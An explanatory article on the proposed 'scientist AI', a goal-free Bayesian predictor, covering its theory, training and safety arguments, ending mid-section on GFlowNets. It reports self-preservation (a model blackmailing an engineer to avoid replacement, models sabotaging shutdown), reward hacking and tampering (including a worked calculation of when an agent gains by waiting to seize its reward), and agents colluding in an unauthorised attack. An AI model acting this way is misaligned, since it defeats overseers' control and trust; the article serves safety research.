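# Scientist AI: building systems that predict the world without pursuing goals

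## What a scientist AI is and the ideas it rests on

A scientist AI is a proposed kind of artificial intelligence that estimates how likely statements about the world are to be true, without choosing its answers for the effects they will have. A user might ask whether a drug will work against a lung disease, or whether running a piece of code would open a security hole, and get back a probability, sometimes with the reasoning behind it. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) proposed the design in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* as a safer alternative to AI systems that plan and act on their own. Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) give the fullest formal account in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, which contains definitions, requirements and proofs but no trained model. Most of them work at LawZero, a nonprofit founded by the computer scientist Yoshua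 Bengio. In September, LawZero (2026) still described the system as under development.

### Agents and predictors

A thermostat measures the temperature of a room, compares it with a setting of, say, 20 degrees, and switches the heating on or off until the two match. A weather forecasting program, by contrast, takes in readings of pressure, wind and humidity and returns a 70 percent chance of rain. People will act on that number, for instance by calling off a picnic, but the calculation doesn't depend on what they do. If the weather office raised the figure to 90 percent so that more people would carry umbrellas, it would be using the forecast to influence the public.

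An agent is a system that selects its outputs to bring about outcomes that its design or training favours. A thermostat is a very simple example. The predictor in a scientist AI is a trained network that takes a question and a context and returns a probability. The question can be about an agent: a program could estimate the chance that the thermostat will switch on at six o'clock without favouring any particular temperature. The 2026 argument by Bengio and colleagues starts from this difference. They want a system that honestly forecasts what agents do and what follows from their actions, and never issues a forecast in order to influence what happens.

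*The Scientist AI*, LawZero's non-technical overview (Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues, 2026), compares such a system to the laws of physics. An apple falls the same way whatever the moral character of the person asleep under the tree. The comparison makes it plausible that a system can predict without having preferences. It does not settle whether training can produce such a network, because the laws of physics were not produced by training, and most of the dispute about the design is over the training.

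Between the thermostat and a fully autonomous AI lie many intermediate cases. Fornasiere and colleagues therefore treat agency as a matter of degree and rest it on three "pillars":

- Affordances are the actions open to a system. A weighing scale can only display a weight, while a language model with internet access can send emails, query databases and run code.
- Goal-directedness is the capacity to hold preferences about how the world turns out. A goal-directed system favours one outcome over another when all else is equal, as a chess engine favours winning over losing.
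- Intelligence covers learning, memory and the ability to reason from what the system has learned.

Each pillar comes in degrees, and a system is agentic to the extent that it scores high on all of them. The thermostat has one affordance, one fixed preference and almost no intelligence, so nobody worries about it. The scientist AI is meant to be highly intelligent, but its design restricts its affordances and goal-directedness. In 2025 Bengio and colleagues argued that removing any one pillar would prevent most ways of losing control of an AI. They still restrict two, because safety engineering calls for redundancy and agency is hard to define precisely.

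The two restrictions are not equally firm. On paper, the predictor has little freedom to act, because it can only return a probability and its training target fixes one correct value for each question. But when a hospital or a finance ministry relies on that probability, it can affect many people and a lot of money. The 2025 paper acknowledges that even an AI confined to a sealed computer retains some affordances through the people who operate it. Much of the safety case therefore has to rest on the absence of goals. The wording on that point has softened somewhat, from eliminating goal-directedness in the 2025 paper to a "marked lack" of it in the March 2026 overview.

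### Theories, evidence and Bayes' rule

The probabilities that the predictor should return come from weighing theories against evidence. A theory is one candidate explanation of the data, usually in the form of a causal model. The model links each statement to its direct causes (a wet street to rain, rain to a warm front) and specifies how the causes produce the effect, allowing for chance.

Every theory starts with a prior, the probability it has before anyone takes the data into account. In the scientist AI the prior favours simplicity: it falls exponentially with the number of bits needed to write the theory down, and in the usual version of this idea each additional bit halves it. The likelihood is the probability of the observed data if the theory were true. Combining the two gives the posterior, the probability of the theory once the data are in. Bayes' rule states how. For a theory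 T and data D,

P(T | D) = P(D | T) × P(T) / P(D)

where P(T) is the prior, P(D | T) the likelihood and P(T | D) the posterior. The term P(D) is the sum of likelihood times prior over all the theories under consideration, and dividing by it makes the posteriors add up to one.

For example, suppose there are only two theories about winter in some town: it rains each day with probability 0.5, or with probability 0.2, independently of other days. If the first three days are all wet, the likelihoods are 0.5³ = 0.125 and 0.2³ = 0.008. With equal priors, the rainier theory has a posterior of 0.125 / 0.133, or about 94 percent. If that theory took three more bits to write down than the other, its prior would be an eighth as large as the other's, and its posterior would be about 66 percent.

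Bengio and colleagues write P₀ for the prior, Dₙ for a dataset of n records and Pₙ for the resulting posterior. They call a predictor honest when its answers approximate Pₙ and are not influenced by any preference about their effects. An honest predictor can still be wrong. If the town in the example is the drier one but had an unusually wet week, the predictor will assign 94 percent probability to the wrong theory, because the evidence supports it. Too little data, a poor prior, or a set of theories that omits the true one can each make the posterior inaccurate.

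Anyone can do the sum by hand with two theories, but the scientist AI has to consider every causal model that natural language, mathematics and computer code can express. Nobody can compute P(D) exactly over all of those models, so a neural network has to approximate it.

### Training a network

A neural network is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable parameters. Training needs a loss, a formula that gives a high number for bad outputs and a low number for good ones. The training program runs the network on examples, works out which small change to each parameter would lower the loss, makes those changes, and repeats this many times.

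One common loss for probabilities, the log loss, is the negative logarithm of the probability the network gave to what happened. If the network forecasts a 70 percent chance of rain, the loss is 0.36 if it rains and 1.20 if it stays dry. If it rains on 30 percent of days with a certain weather pattern, the average loss on those days is lowest when the network predicts 30 percent. If an engineer doubles the penalty on rainy days, perhaps because users complain more about getting wet, the average loss is lowest at 0.6 / 1.3, and the network learns to predict 46 percent. Fornasiere and colleagues use this kind of weighting to mark the boundary of goal-directedness. They say a classifier has a preference if its training artificially counts one class double, but not if it is trained on the plain log loss.

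Today's AI systems get their abilities mainly from two kinds of training. In imitation learning, the network learns to reproduce what people wrote or did. The best-known example is a language model learning to continue human text. In reinforcement learning, the system produces outputs, receives a numerical reward, and is adjusted to increase the reward it can expect in future. For chatbots, the reward often reflects human raters' approval. LawZero's researchers distrust both methods as a basis for the predictor. They argue that imitation can copy human drives along with human knowledge, and that reinforcement learning selects outputs for their effects. In *Why are AI agents lying, cheating and coordinating?*, Bengio pointed to recent incidents in which AI agents had worked together towards goals nobody had given them.

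Bengio and colleagues require the predictor's loss to reach zero only when every answer equals the posterior. Training must also not reward or penalise the predictor for what would happen if someone deployed its answers. The predictor can still be asked about consequences. For example, training may penalise it for misjudging how likely a flood is, but must not favour it because its answers would help to prevent one.

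### From raw sources to a released answer

The 2026 paper describes the system as a pipeline: software rewrites the raw sources, a predictor learns from the rewritten versions, and ordinary code controls what is released. One of the paper's examples of a valid statement is "It rains in Montreal on January 1st, 2030", which is either true or false, although nobody yet knows which. This example can show how a question moves through the pipeline, using invented records and numbers.

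Contextualization, the rewriting step, turns source material into statements that are true as they stand. For example, the sources on Montreal's weather might include a measuring station's rain gauge log and a newspaper column complaining that the city no longer gets proper winters. The gauge reading enters as a fact because it is a direct measurement. The column enters as a record that a certain columnist made the claim in a certain paper on a certain date. That record is correct even if the columnist is wrong, and the predictor treats the truth of the claim as another unknown to estimate. Most text is handled like the column, and only direct measurements, the outputs of executed programs and proven statements enter as facts. Bengio and colleagues specify what contextualization must achieve but give no finished algorithm for it.

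The predictor then trains on the rewritten records, starting from random parameters rather than an existing language model. Given a context x and a statement y, it outputs Q(y | x), its estimate of the posterior probability Pₙ(y | x). In the Montreal example, y is the statement about rain, and x might be the statement that December 2029 was unusually mild. The predictor can answer directly or work through intermediate statements that a second component, the Explainer, proposes. Suppose the Explainer proposes "A warm front reaches Montreal on the night of December 31st, 2029". The predictor gives this a probability of 20 percent, and puts the chance of rain at 60 percent with the front and 5 percent without it. The combined probability of rain is 0.2 × 0.6 + 0.8 × 0.05, or 16 percent. In practice the system would average over several sets of sampled statements, and it could show them to the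 user to explain the figure.

This division of labour has changed since 2025. The original plan had a "world model" that generated theories in proportion to their posterior probability and an "inference machine" that used those theories to answer questions. In the 2026 version, the Explainer only proposes statements, and the predictor supplies all the probabilities. Fornasiere and colleagues call these two parts the generator and the estimator. They conclude that the generator need not meet the same safety standard as the estimator, and may even produce misleading or self-serving arguments, provided that the estimator evaluates them neutrally. However, if the estimator is faulty, there is no independent source of probabilities to correct it.

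The answer of 16 percent first goes to the scaffold, inspectable code that calls the predictor and can release the answer to the user or withhold it. A guardrail in the scaffold queries the predictor again about how much releasing the answer would raise the risk of a specified harm, compared with saying nothing. If the increase reaches a set threshold, the system returns the symbol "noprediction" instead of a number. A rain forecast for New Year's Day would pass, but an estimate of whether a given recipe yields a nerve agent should be withheld. The scaffold also has to handle forecasts that change the outcome they predict. For example, publishing a share price forecast can move the price, so the code must look for a figure that remains accurate once traders have seen it.

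The guardrail chooses between actions according to their consequences, which is a modest form of agency. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge this. They aim to keep goals out of the predictor's parameters, where nobody can easily read them, and to put any agency the system needs into explicit code that people can audit.

The system as a whole may therefore be an agent even if the predictor is not. For example, a scaffold can take proposals from an untrusted AI agent, have the predictor estimate the harm each one might do, and carry out those with low enough estimates. In 2025 Bengio and colleagues described a more worrying route, in which a user's program repeatedly asks what an agent with a certain goal would do next, carries out the answer, and includes the results as context for the next question. Similarly, a program that reads the weather forecast every hour and turns on the heating ahead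 of a cold front is an agent by the definition above, even though the forecasting program hasn't changed. The safety theorem of 2026 covers only misalignment that arises in the predictor itself, not agents that people build on top of it or the deliberate misuse of honest answers.

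## Why its proponents want an AI without goals

The case for an AI without goals starts from a worry about how companies train today's systems. In 2025 Bengio and colleagues argued that current methods could produce agents more capable than people, with goals that conflict with human interests, and that people might then lose control for good. Their argument comes down to four premises:

1. Capable agents tend to acquire self-preservation and power as subgoals, because both help with almost any other goal.
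2. Reinforcement learning encourages a system to game its reward and, in the extreme case, to seize control of it.
3. Imitation learning passes on human drives along with human knowledge.
4. A system can understand the world without any of these.

If all four hold, developers can build an AI that understands the world without giving it goals. Bengio and colleagues don't claim to know how likely a catastrophe is, so they appeal to the precautionary principle: when an outcome could be as bad as human extinction and nobody can estimate its probability, developers should assess the danger before they take the risk. Showing only that a premise is uncertain therefore doesn't answer their argument.

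The 2026 paper by Bengio and colleagues traces these dangers to implicit agency, goal-directed behaviour that the designers never specified. It cites chatbots' tendency to flatter users as a present-day example of misalignment. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026), the press release for that paper, warns that imitation and training on outcomes can make a system goal-directed without anyone noticing.

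### Self-preservation as a means to other goals

An AI agent cannot book a flight or look for a cure if it is switched off, so staying on is an instrumental goal, one it pursues because it helps to achieve something else. Money, computing power and influence over people are useful in the same way. Bengio and colleagues conclude that even an agent with a harmless assignment could have reason to resist shutdown, and to hide its intentions while its operators are stronger than it is.

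A simple example shows why this might hold for most goals. Suppose an agent faces four possible outcomes. One is being switched off now, and the other three require it to stay on. If each outcome is equally likely to be the one the agent most prefers, it does better by staying on in three cases out of four. Turner, Smith and colleagues proved more generally in *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (2021) that most reward functions make it optimal to keep options open in a broad class of decision problems.

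Both calculations treat goals as random. The philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow made the same assumption in *Instrumental Divergence* (2024) and found only partial support for the premise. He concluded that agents with random desires would tend to make choices that leave less to chance, preserve their current desires and leave more options for later. He found no general tendency towards self-preservation or gathering resources, and judged the support for predictions of catastrophe weak at best. In practice, training doesn't produce random goals. A system trained to stop on request may not resist stopping, and an agent has little reason to acquire a data centre for a ten-minute task. The premise is most plausible for agents with open-ended goals and long planning horizons, which companies are trying to build.

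### Gaming and tampering with the reward

The reward in reinforcement learning is only a stand-in for what the designers want, and a system can exploit the difference, which is called reward hacking. Bengio and colleagues give the example of an AI whose goal is to make deadly diseases rarer, which it could achieve by eliminating all life. In a real but much smaller case, Palisade Research asked language models in 2025 to win against a strong chess program, and some tampered with the game instead of playing it. Models with extra training in reasoning, which relies heavily on reinforcement learning, often did so unprompted, while older models did so only after being told that normal play would fail.

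Reward tampering goes further, because the system takes over the mechanism that delivers its reward, a number in a computer's memory. The 2025 paper compares this to a bear cub whose trainer rewards tricks with fish. Once the bear is grown, it can take the fish itself and then has no reason to do the tricks.

An invented example shows why an agent that maximised reward would wait for a good chance to tamper with it. Suppose the agent receives 1 unit of reward for each request it satisfies, succeeds 60 percent of the time, and values each step's reward at 99 percent of the previous step's. Continuing to satisfy requests is then worth 0.6 / (1 − 0.99), or 60 units. Setting its own reward to 1 at every step would be worth 100, and behaving well for 20 steps first would still be worth about 93. If the operators would shut the agent down for good after a failed attempt, tampering is worth attempting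 only when the chance of success is above 60 percent, so the agent would behave well until it was capable enough to reach that threshold. Bengio and colleagues accordingly expect the mere possibility of tampering to create incentives for deception and self-preservation.

All of this describes the best strategy for collecting reward, but training may never produce an agent that follows it. Alex Turner, the lead author of the power-seeking theorem, made this objection in *Reward Is Not the Optimization Target* (2022). In his account, reward changes the network's parameters, but the resulting network need not pursue reward. The 2025 paper accepts that an agent would probably get no chance to tamper during training, but expects a clever one to work out the possibility by reasoning. An agent would act on that reasoning only if it already valued reward, which is the point in dispute.

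Bengio and colleagues cite an experiment in which Di Langosco and colleagues (2022) rewarded an agent for collecting a coin at the end of a video game level. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and ran to the end of the level as before. Training had produced a goal that nobody intended, which supports the worry about implicit agency. But the goal was to reach a place in the game and had nothing to do with the reward signal, which is some evidence against the argument that advanced agents will go on to seize their reward mechanism. The evidence for reward hacking is good, but that further argument is much more speculative.

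### What imitation passes on

People write to persuade, to impress or to get a job, and a network that learns to continue their text also learns how they pursue such aims. Bengio and colleagues add that a language model learns from many kinds of people. The wording of a prompt can lead it to imitate any of them, including those who would lie to protect themselves, and the operator cannot anticipate every prompt. In *AI Catastrophic Risks & Scientist AI Solution*, Bengio (2025) called it a plausible hypothesis that some of the self-preserving behaviour in current models comes from this imitation.

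Some of the best work on the other side comes from Michael Cohen, who co-wrote both the 2025 and the 2026 papers. In *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (2021), Cohen, Hutter and Nanda designed an imitator that deliberately underestimates the probability of each action its human demonstrator might take, and uses the remaining probability to ask the demonstrator for help. Suppose one plausible model of a driver gives a 70 percent chance of braking and 30 percent of swerving, and another gives 80 and 20. The imitator could brake with probability 0.7, swerve with probability 0.2 and ask for help with probability 0.1. Cohen, Hutter and Nanda proved an upper limit on how likely the imitator is to cause events that would have been unlikely with the demonstrator in charge, and showed that the requests for help soon become rare. In 2025 Cohen and Hutter published *Imitation learning is probably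 existentially safe*.

*Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) likewise argues that imitating safe humans has many of the safety benefits of predicting them. But it sees no reason to expect a pure imitator to become more capable than the people it copies. Bengio and colleagues are less sure of that limit, since an AI can draw on the knowledge of millions of authors, run many copies of itself and use fast search tools.

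The danger of imitation depends largely on whom the AI imitates. A system that cautiously imitates one careful person, who remains available for questions, is very different from a network trained on the internet. The premise is a convincing criticism of language models, but it doesn't show that imitation is dangerous in itself.

### Three cases of misbehaving agents

In *Introducing LawZero*, Bengio described recent incidents as early warning signs. One comes from Anthropic's May 2025 safety report on its model Claude Opus 4. Testers had the model act as an assistant at a fictional company and told it to consider the long-term consequences of its actions for its goals. It read emails implying that a newer system would soon replace it and that the engineer responsible for the replacement was having an affair. Even when the emails said the new system was more capable and shared the model's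 values, the model threatened to expose the affair in 84 percent of runs. Anthropic had designed the scenario to leave the model few options other than blackmail or accepting its replacement.

Bengio reads results like this as a sign of an implicit drive for self-preservation. They show that a model can use private information to avoid replacement without being told to. They don't establish a persistent drive, because the prompt brought up goals and the plot resembles a thriller, so the model may have continued the story as a novelist would. That would still be a concern, because it's roughly what the premise about imitation predicts, and a threat sent to a real engineer would do the same damage.

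Schlatter, Weinstein-Raun and Ladish ran a test closer to the instrumental argument in *Incomplete tasks induce shutdown resistance in some frontier LLMs* (2026). They gave models a series of simple tasks and warned them that the computer would shut down before they finished. Several models sabotaged the shutdown mechanism, some even after being explicitly told to allow it, and in one condition this happened in up to 97 percent of runs. Staying on helped the models finish their work, which is all the instrumental argument requires. However, the rate varied considerably with the wording and placement of the instruction. A model that gives too much weight to finishing its task and misjudges which instruction takes priority would behave in much the same way.

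The third case was a real attack rather than a fictional scenario. In July 2026 Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, disclosed that its systems had been attacked. OpenAI found in its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (August 2026) that its own AI agents had probably carried out the attack during a test of hacking ability. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reported in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (August 2026) that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board, and that about 700 joined the attack. According to METR, their main motive seemed to be to understand how the test's scoring program worked, rather than to steal the answers.

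If METR's account is right, agents can coordinate on a harmful course that their developer didn't choose. The agents' interest in the scoring program also fits the premise about reward. But wanting to understand a scoring program is different from wanting to survive or gain lasting power, and the test itself called for hacking. METR was also tentative about the motive.

The models in all three cases had been trained with both imitation and reinforcement learning, so the cases can't show which method was responsible. They also provide no evidence about whether a system trained with neither method would be free of goals.

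### Predicting without preferring

Bengio compares current AI training to training an actor, who learns to imitate people or to please them. He would rather train AI to be like a psychologist, who can study a sociopath without behaving like one. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers advice organisation, he said this requires changing only the training objective and how the data is processed.

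Fornasiere and colleagues use a comparison with the laws of physics to show that prediction needs no preferences. The same equations govern a bear and the salmon it is chasing, and a simulation based on them could predict the outcome without favouring either animal. The comparison therefore also supports the slightly stronger claim that a system can represent goals in detail without having any itself.

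The analogy is limited because nobody can compute the weather atom by atom. A practical predictor has to leave things out and choose which explanations to use its limited computing time on. The writer Gwern Branwen based an objection on this in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* (2016), arguing that systems that choose their own data and computations will outperform passive ones, and that competition will favour them. Bengio and colleagues answer that explicit code can make such choices, and that any learned part that selects tools should count as successful only when it improves the training objective. Whether that is enough for scientific research depends on how much of an experiment a predictor can design.

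Unlike predictions in physics, predictions about people can also change the outcome. A bank may fail because a respected forecaster said that it would, whereas an astronomer's forecast has no effect on a planet's orbit.

### Accuracy as a goal

The bank example leads to an objection that the 2025 paper raises to its own proposal. "Be accurate" looks like a goal, and a system that maximised its long-term accuracy could benefit from making the world more predictable. Under the log loss, a correct forecast of 50 percent has an average loss of 0.69, compared with 0.06 for a correct forecast of 99 percent. Suppose the bank has an even chance of surviving, but announcing that it will almost certainly fail would cause a run and make the forecast true. Training that scored forecasts on what happened after publication would favour a forecaster that caused the run.

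Consequence invariance is the part of the design meant to prevent this. Training uses a fixed dataset, so the predictor's answers can't alter the records it is trained on. Developers also may not choose between versions of the predictor by comparing their errors after release. The only way to lower the loss is then to describe the data better. Fornasiere and colleagues note that a good predictor must still account for the effects of its own forecasts. This requires it to evaluate what would happen if it answered differently, and they list doing so accurately as an open problem.

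This answer is in some tension with the argument about reward tampering. If a clever agent can discover that all its past rewards came from a number in memory and start to pursue that number, a clever predictor might do the same with its loss. Bengio and colleagues need a relevant difference between the two, and the best candidate is what each kind of training reinforces. Reinforcement learning strengthens actions that lead to later reward through their effects on the world, so it gives a system practice in steering events. The predictor's training scores each answer against fixed data and never gives it that practice. On Turner's view, a network need not value its loss or its reward, so someone who accepts that view has less to explain but also less reason to fear reward tampering.

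## Weighing competing theories instead of giving one answer

Most data fit more than one explanation. If five laboratory animals stay healthy after a dose of a new compound, the compound may be harmless, or it may make one animal in five ill and by chance none of these five got sick. In 2025 Bengio and colleagues objected that ordinary training lets a network settle on one explanation when several fit about equally well, and so answer with more confidence than the evidence supports. They proposed keeping all plausible theories and averaging their predictions.

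### Averaging over theories

In the 2025 design, the world model generates the theories and the inference machine combines them to answer questions. Bengio and colleagues separate the two because describing how something works usually takes much less information than answering questions about it. The rules of the board game Go fit on a page of code, but nobody can compute perfect play, and even playing well takes a large network. A program that has the rules can practise on as many simulated games as its computers allow. The inference machine would likewise learn largely from cases that the world model generates, so there would only need to be enough real data to identify the best theories. Bengio and colleagues concede that this approach has done best in games and simulations, where the rules are known in advance, and less well where a system has to learn them.

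The 2025 paper contains no equations, but Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024), in *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, give the formula for the averaged prediction. For a question x, a possible answer y and data D, it is

P(y | x, D) = Σ P(T | D) × P(y | x, T)

where the sum runs over all theories T. Each theory yields a probability for the answer, and its posterior determines how much that probability counts. The formula assumes that the question itself contains no evidence about which theory is right. If x reported that a sixth animal had died, the system would first have to update the posteriors.

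Suppose there are three theories about the compound, under which the probability that it makes an animal ill is 0.001, 0.2 and 0.95 respectively. The theories have priors of 0.5, 0.25 and 0.25. The experimenters dose five animals and none falls ill.

| Chance of illness per animal | Prior | Likelihood of five healthy animals | Prior × likelihood | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.5 | 0.999⁵ = 0.995 | 0.4975 | 0.86 |
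| 0.2 | 0.25 | 0.8⁵ = 0.328 | 0.0819 | 0.14 |
| 0.95 | 0.25 | 0.05⁵ = 0.0000003 | 0.00000008 | nearly 0 |

Dividing each product by the sum of all three, 0.579, gives the posteriors. The averaged risk for the next animal is 0.86 × 0.001 + 0.14 × 0.2, or about 0.029. Before the test it was 0.288, mostly because of the third theory, which the five healthy animals have nearly ruled out.

A system that kept only the most likely theory would put the risk at 0.001, about 29 times lower than the averaged risk. If the sixth animal falls ill, the posterior of the 0.2 theory jumps from 14 to 97 percent, and the averaged risk rises to 19 percent. The system can revise its estimate this much after one observation because it never discarded the less likely theory.

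The average also hides how much the theories disagree. If a farmer gave the compound to 1,000 animals, a risk of 0.029 would suggest 29 illnesses, but one of the two surviving theories predicts about one and the other about 200. Someone deciding whether to use the compound would want to know that, so it's useful to see the theories as well as the average. A guardrail can also be more cautious and use the most alarming theory that remains plausible instead of the average.

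### The preference for short descriptions

Under the description-length prior, a theory's prior probability halves with each additional bit needed to describe it, so the priors in the example fit if the first theory can be described in one bit fewer than each of the others.

Some preference of this kind is unavoidable, because infinitely many theories can't all have the same probability if their probabilities must add up to one. The preference also helps when the data can't distinguish between theories. For example, the theory that the compound is harmless until the end of the year and deadly afterwards fits the five healthy animals exactly as well as the theory that it is always harmless, and no experiment before New Year can tell the two apart. But a description of the first theory has to include a date and a second effect. If that takes ten more bits, the theory's prior is 1,024 times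 smaller, and it stays 1,024 times less probable than the simpler theory until the date arrives. Bengio and colleagues rely on the same penalty to make theories with hidden goals improbable.

However, the length of a theory depends on the language it is written in. In a language with a single short word for "harmless until New Year and deadly afterwards", the odd theory would be the shorter one. A standard result in computer science limits this effect. Any general-purpose programming language can express a translator for any other, so switching languages changes a theory's length by at most the length of the translator. If the translator were ten bits long in each direction, one theory could become ten bits longer and another ten bits shorter, which would shift the odds between them by a factor of about a million at most. Each healthy animal raises the odds of the 0.001 theory over the 0.2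 theory by a factor of 1.25, so 63 healthy animals would offset the largest possible shift.

A real translator would take far more than ten bits. The design also allows theories written in ordinary language, whose "length" is harder to define. The 2025 paper leaves open how to choose the language and whether Bayesian methods can be neutral enough between theories.

The prior affects the answer less as data accumulates. If the first two priors in the example were swapped, so that the 0.2 theory started at 0.5 and the 0.001 theory at 0.25, the averaged risk after five healthy animals would be 8 percent instead of 2.9. After 20 healthy animals, it would be 0.56 percent instead of 0.22, and the gap would keep shrinking with more. For an event with no close precedent, however, there may be no further data comparable to the last 15 animals, and the prior then largely determines the answer. This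 is the usual situation with the catastrophes that most worry the designers.

### When no theory is correct

In 2024 Bengio and colleagues proved that the posterior probability of the true theory approaches one as data accumulate. The proof assumes that the true theory is among those considered, that its prior probability is above zero, and that the observations are independent draws from the same source.

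Averaging protects against picking the wrong theory from the list, but not against the true theory being missing from it. In that case, the posterior concentrates on the theories closest to the true one in relative entropy, which measures how much less probable, on average, a theory makes the observations than the truth does, on a logarithmic scale. The closest theory can still be badly wrong. Suppose the compound really makes 3 percent of animals ill, and the experimenters dose 100 animals and see three illnesses. The 0.2 theory predicts about 20 illnesses, and the 97 healthy animals count against it more heavily than the three sick ones count against the 0.001 theory. With the original priors, the 0.001 theory gets a posterior of 99.8 percent. The averaged risk is then 0.14 percent, more than 20 times too low, although the raw results suggest about 3 percent. Testing more animals would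 only make the system more certain of the 0.001 theory.

Bengio and colleagues (2026) therefore assume that at least one causal model in the class is correct, meaning that it reproduces the true probabilities. In support, they point out that theories can use natural language, mathematics and computer code of any length. The Church–Turing thesis holds that a computer program can carry out any step-by-step calculation, so every known scientific model would be expressible. This would prevent the failure above, because a program can include a rate of 3 percent as easily as one of 20 percent.

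But the assumption is stronger than this argument can support. Known scientific models are approximations, so a language that can express all of them may still be unable to express an exactly correct one. An exact model of the world would also have to include the predictor and the people who react to its answers, and the 2026 paper acknowledges that this complicates the modelling. The safety theorem doesn't solve the problem, because it measures the risk of harm by the posterior rather than the unknown truth, so its guarantee doesn't cover hazards missing from the posterior.

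The search may also miss a theory that the language can express, which affects the answer just as if the language had excluded it. Bengio and colleagues suggest giving the system every theory that human scientists have proposed, so that it at least evaluates the known ones. They accept that this doesn't guarantee it will find a better one.

The assumption that observations are independent is another weak point, because newspapers copy one another and researchers build on earlier results. The 2024 paper gives a counterexample in which observations aren't independent and the posterior probability of the true theory doesn't approach one. The 2026 paper instead requires that the growing dataset eventually carry as much information about the causal model as everything observable could. This suits real sources better, but it's hard to see how anyone would check it.

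### Keeping both physics and chemistry

Quantum physics and chemistry both describe molecules, but physics is more fundamental and more accurate. If theories must share a total probability of one, it might seem that physics should get all of it and chemistry none.

Bengio and colleagues argue that limited computing power keeps any single theory from scoring best on every question. To score a theory, the inference machine has to work out how probable the data are under it. Nobody can calculate this exactly for a large molecule from the equations of quantum physics, so the machine has to approximate, and a poor approximation tends to underestimate the probability. Chemical rules are less general and less exact, but they take little computation to apply, so they score better on large molecules. Biological theories, in turn, score better on systems that are too large for chemistry.

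In the 2026 version, Bengio and colleagues treat each causal model as a statement that can be true or false, and several can be true at once. For example, one model might derive an object's mass in pounds from its mass in kilograms, and another might do the reverse. No data could distinguish these models, and there is no need to choose between them. A single causal model can also contain overlapping theories, such as physics and chemistry.

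Scientists work in much the same way, and a system that used quantum physics for every question would be useless. The drawback is that the scores now depend on the computing budget as well as the evidence. A correct theory can lose to one that needs less computation, and its low score doesn't show whether the computing budget or the data was responsible. The winning theory may then fail on cases unlike those in the data.

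### Fast and slow answers

The 2026 predictor assigns probabilities directly to statements, so the design no longer needs a network that generates whole theories. The posterior over causal models still defines the right answer. LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI* describes the predictor as a "queryable" network of theories. According to Fornasiere and colleagues, the causal model is only implicit in the predictor, and the other component extracts the relevant parts of it. A user can therefore inspect the parts that come up in an explanation, but not a list of complete theories with their weights, which the 2025 design would have provided at least in principle.

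The predictor's fast answer comes straight from the neural network, much like a person's intuition. It takes little computation, but it can be inconsistent with other answers and unreliable on unfamiliar questions. The predictor reaches its slow answer by using statements that the Explainer proposes, such as the one about the warm front in the Montreal forecast. When Bengio announced LawZero, he had already outlined a similar approach that treats structured chains of thought as latent variables that explain the observed facts.

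The 2026 paper illustrates the slow answer with a proof sketch, to which this example adds invented numbers. Let x be a set of axioms and y a conjecture, to which the fast answer gives a probability of 60 percent. The Explainer proposes a sketch that derives the conjecture from two lemmas. The latent variable is whether the lemmas are true. The predictor gives the first lemma 95 percent, and the second 90 percent if the first is true, so both are true with probability 0.95 × 0.9 = 0.855. It gives the conjecture 98 percent if both are true and 40 percent otherwise, since there may be another proof. The slow answer is 0.855 × 0.98 + 0.145 × 0.4, or about 90 percent. If the predictor had noticed a mistake in the second lemma and given it only 10 percent, the slow answer would have been about 46 percent. Sounding convincing therefore doesn't help a faulty sketch, as long as the predictor catches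 the fault.

The 2025 paper calls doubt about the conjecture computational uncertainty, because more computation reduces it. If the axioms settle the conjecture, a system with unlimited computing power would assign it a probability of 0 or 1. More data would not reduce this doubt the way testing more animals would reduce doubt about the compound.

If the predictor's probabilities were exact, the fast and slow answers would always agree, whichever statements the Explainer proposed, because splitting a question into cases doesn't change its probability. Bengio and colleagues therefore describe the Explainer as a way to save computation rather than an independent source of truth. During training, its proposals also let the predictor learn about things that don't appear directly in any record. During use, they help because a network may estimate the probabilities of two short lemmas more reliably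 than that of a whole conjecture.

When the probabilities are only approximate, however, the choice of statements can change the answer. An Explainer that tended to propose statements to which the predictor assigns inaccurate probabilities would bias the average. Using several sets of statements evens out random differences between them, but not an error they share. The 2026 paper has no trained model, so there is no measurement of how much this bias would matter or how much accuracy the slow answers would add.

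## Sampling hypotheses with neural networks, and what it costs

No one can average exactly over every possible theory, so a scientist AI's probabilities can only be as good as its neural networks' approximation of that average.

### Why the exact posterior is out of reach

Suppose a theory consists only of arrows showing which variables directly cause which others, with no loops. Three variables allow 25 such causal graphs, five allow 29,281, and ten allow about 4 × 10¹⁸. A computer that scored a billion graphs a second would take more than 130 years to score all the ten-variable graphs. For twenty variables, the number of graphs has 73 digits.

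Answering a question can be hard even under a single known theory. In 2025 Bengio and colleagues used the example of wet grass. A causal theory directly gives the probability that the grass is wet if it rains. Working out the probability that it rained if the grass is wet requires considering every other way the grass could have got wet, including snow and sprinklers. With 50 unobserved yes-or-no variables, there are about 10¹⁵ combinations to add up.

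Cooper (1990), in *The Computational Complexity of Probabilistic Inference Using Bayesian Belief Networks*, proved that exact inference in causal networks is NP-hard. A fast method that worked on every network would also solve a huge class of search puzzles that nobody knows how to solve quickly, so there is probably no such method. Dagum and Luby (1993), in *Approximating Probabilistic Inference in Bayesian Belief Networks Is NP-Hard*, proved the same for estimates that are guaranteed to be off by less than 0.5. Always answering 50 percent is never off by more than 0.5, so no fast method is likely to guarantee even slightly better accuracy in the worst case.

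These results concern the hardest networks, and many real ones are easier. Still, the results suggest that a neural network that answers every question quickly will get some of them badly wrong. Bengio and colleagues accept this in their 2026 paper, which guarantees accuracy only in the limit of unlimited data and computation, and relies on safety margins and withheld answers to deal with the remaining error.

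### How a GFlowNet works

For simple causal graphs, it is easy to score one theory by multiplying its prior by its likelihood, which gives a number proportional to its posterior probability. Computing P(D), the sum of these scores over all theories, is hard. Amortized inference does most of this work during training. Engineers train a network once, which takes a lot of computation, and the network then handles each new question quickly.

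A generative flow network, or GFlowNet, builds objects step by step and learns to produce each finished object with probability proportional to its score. If three objects have scores of 1, 2 and 5, a fully trained GFlowNet produces them with probabilities 1/8, 2/8 and 5/8. A system that maximised the score would always produce the third object.

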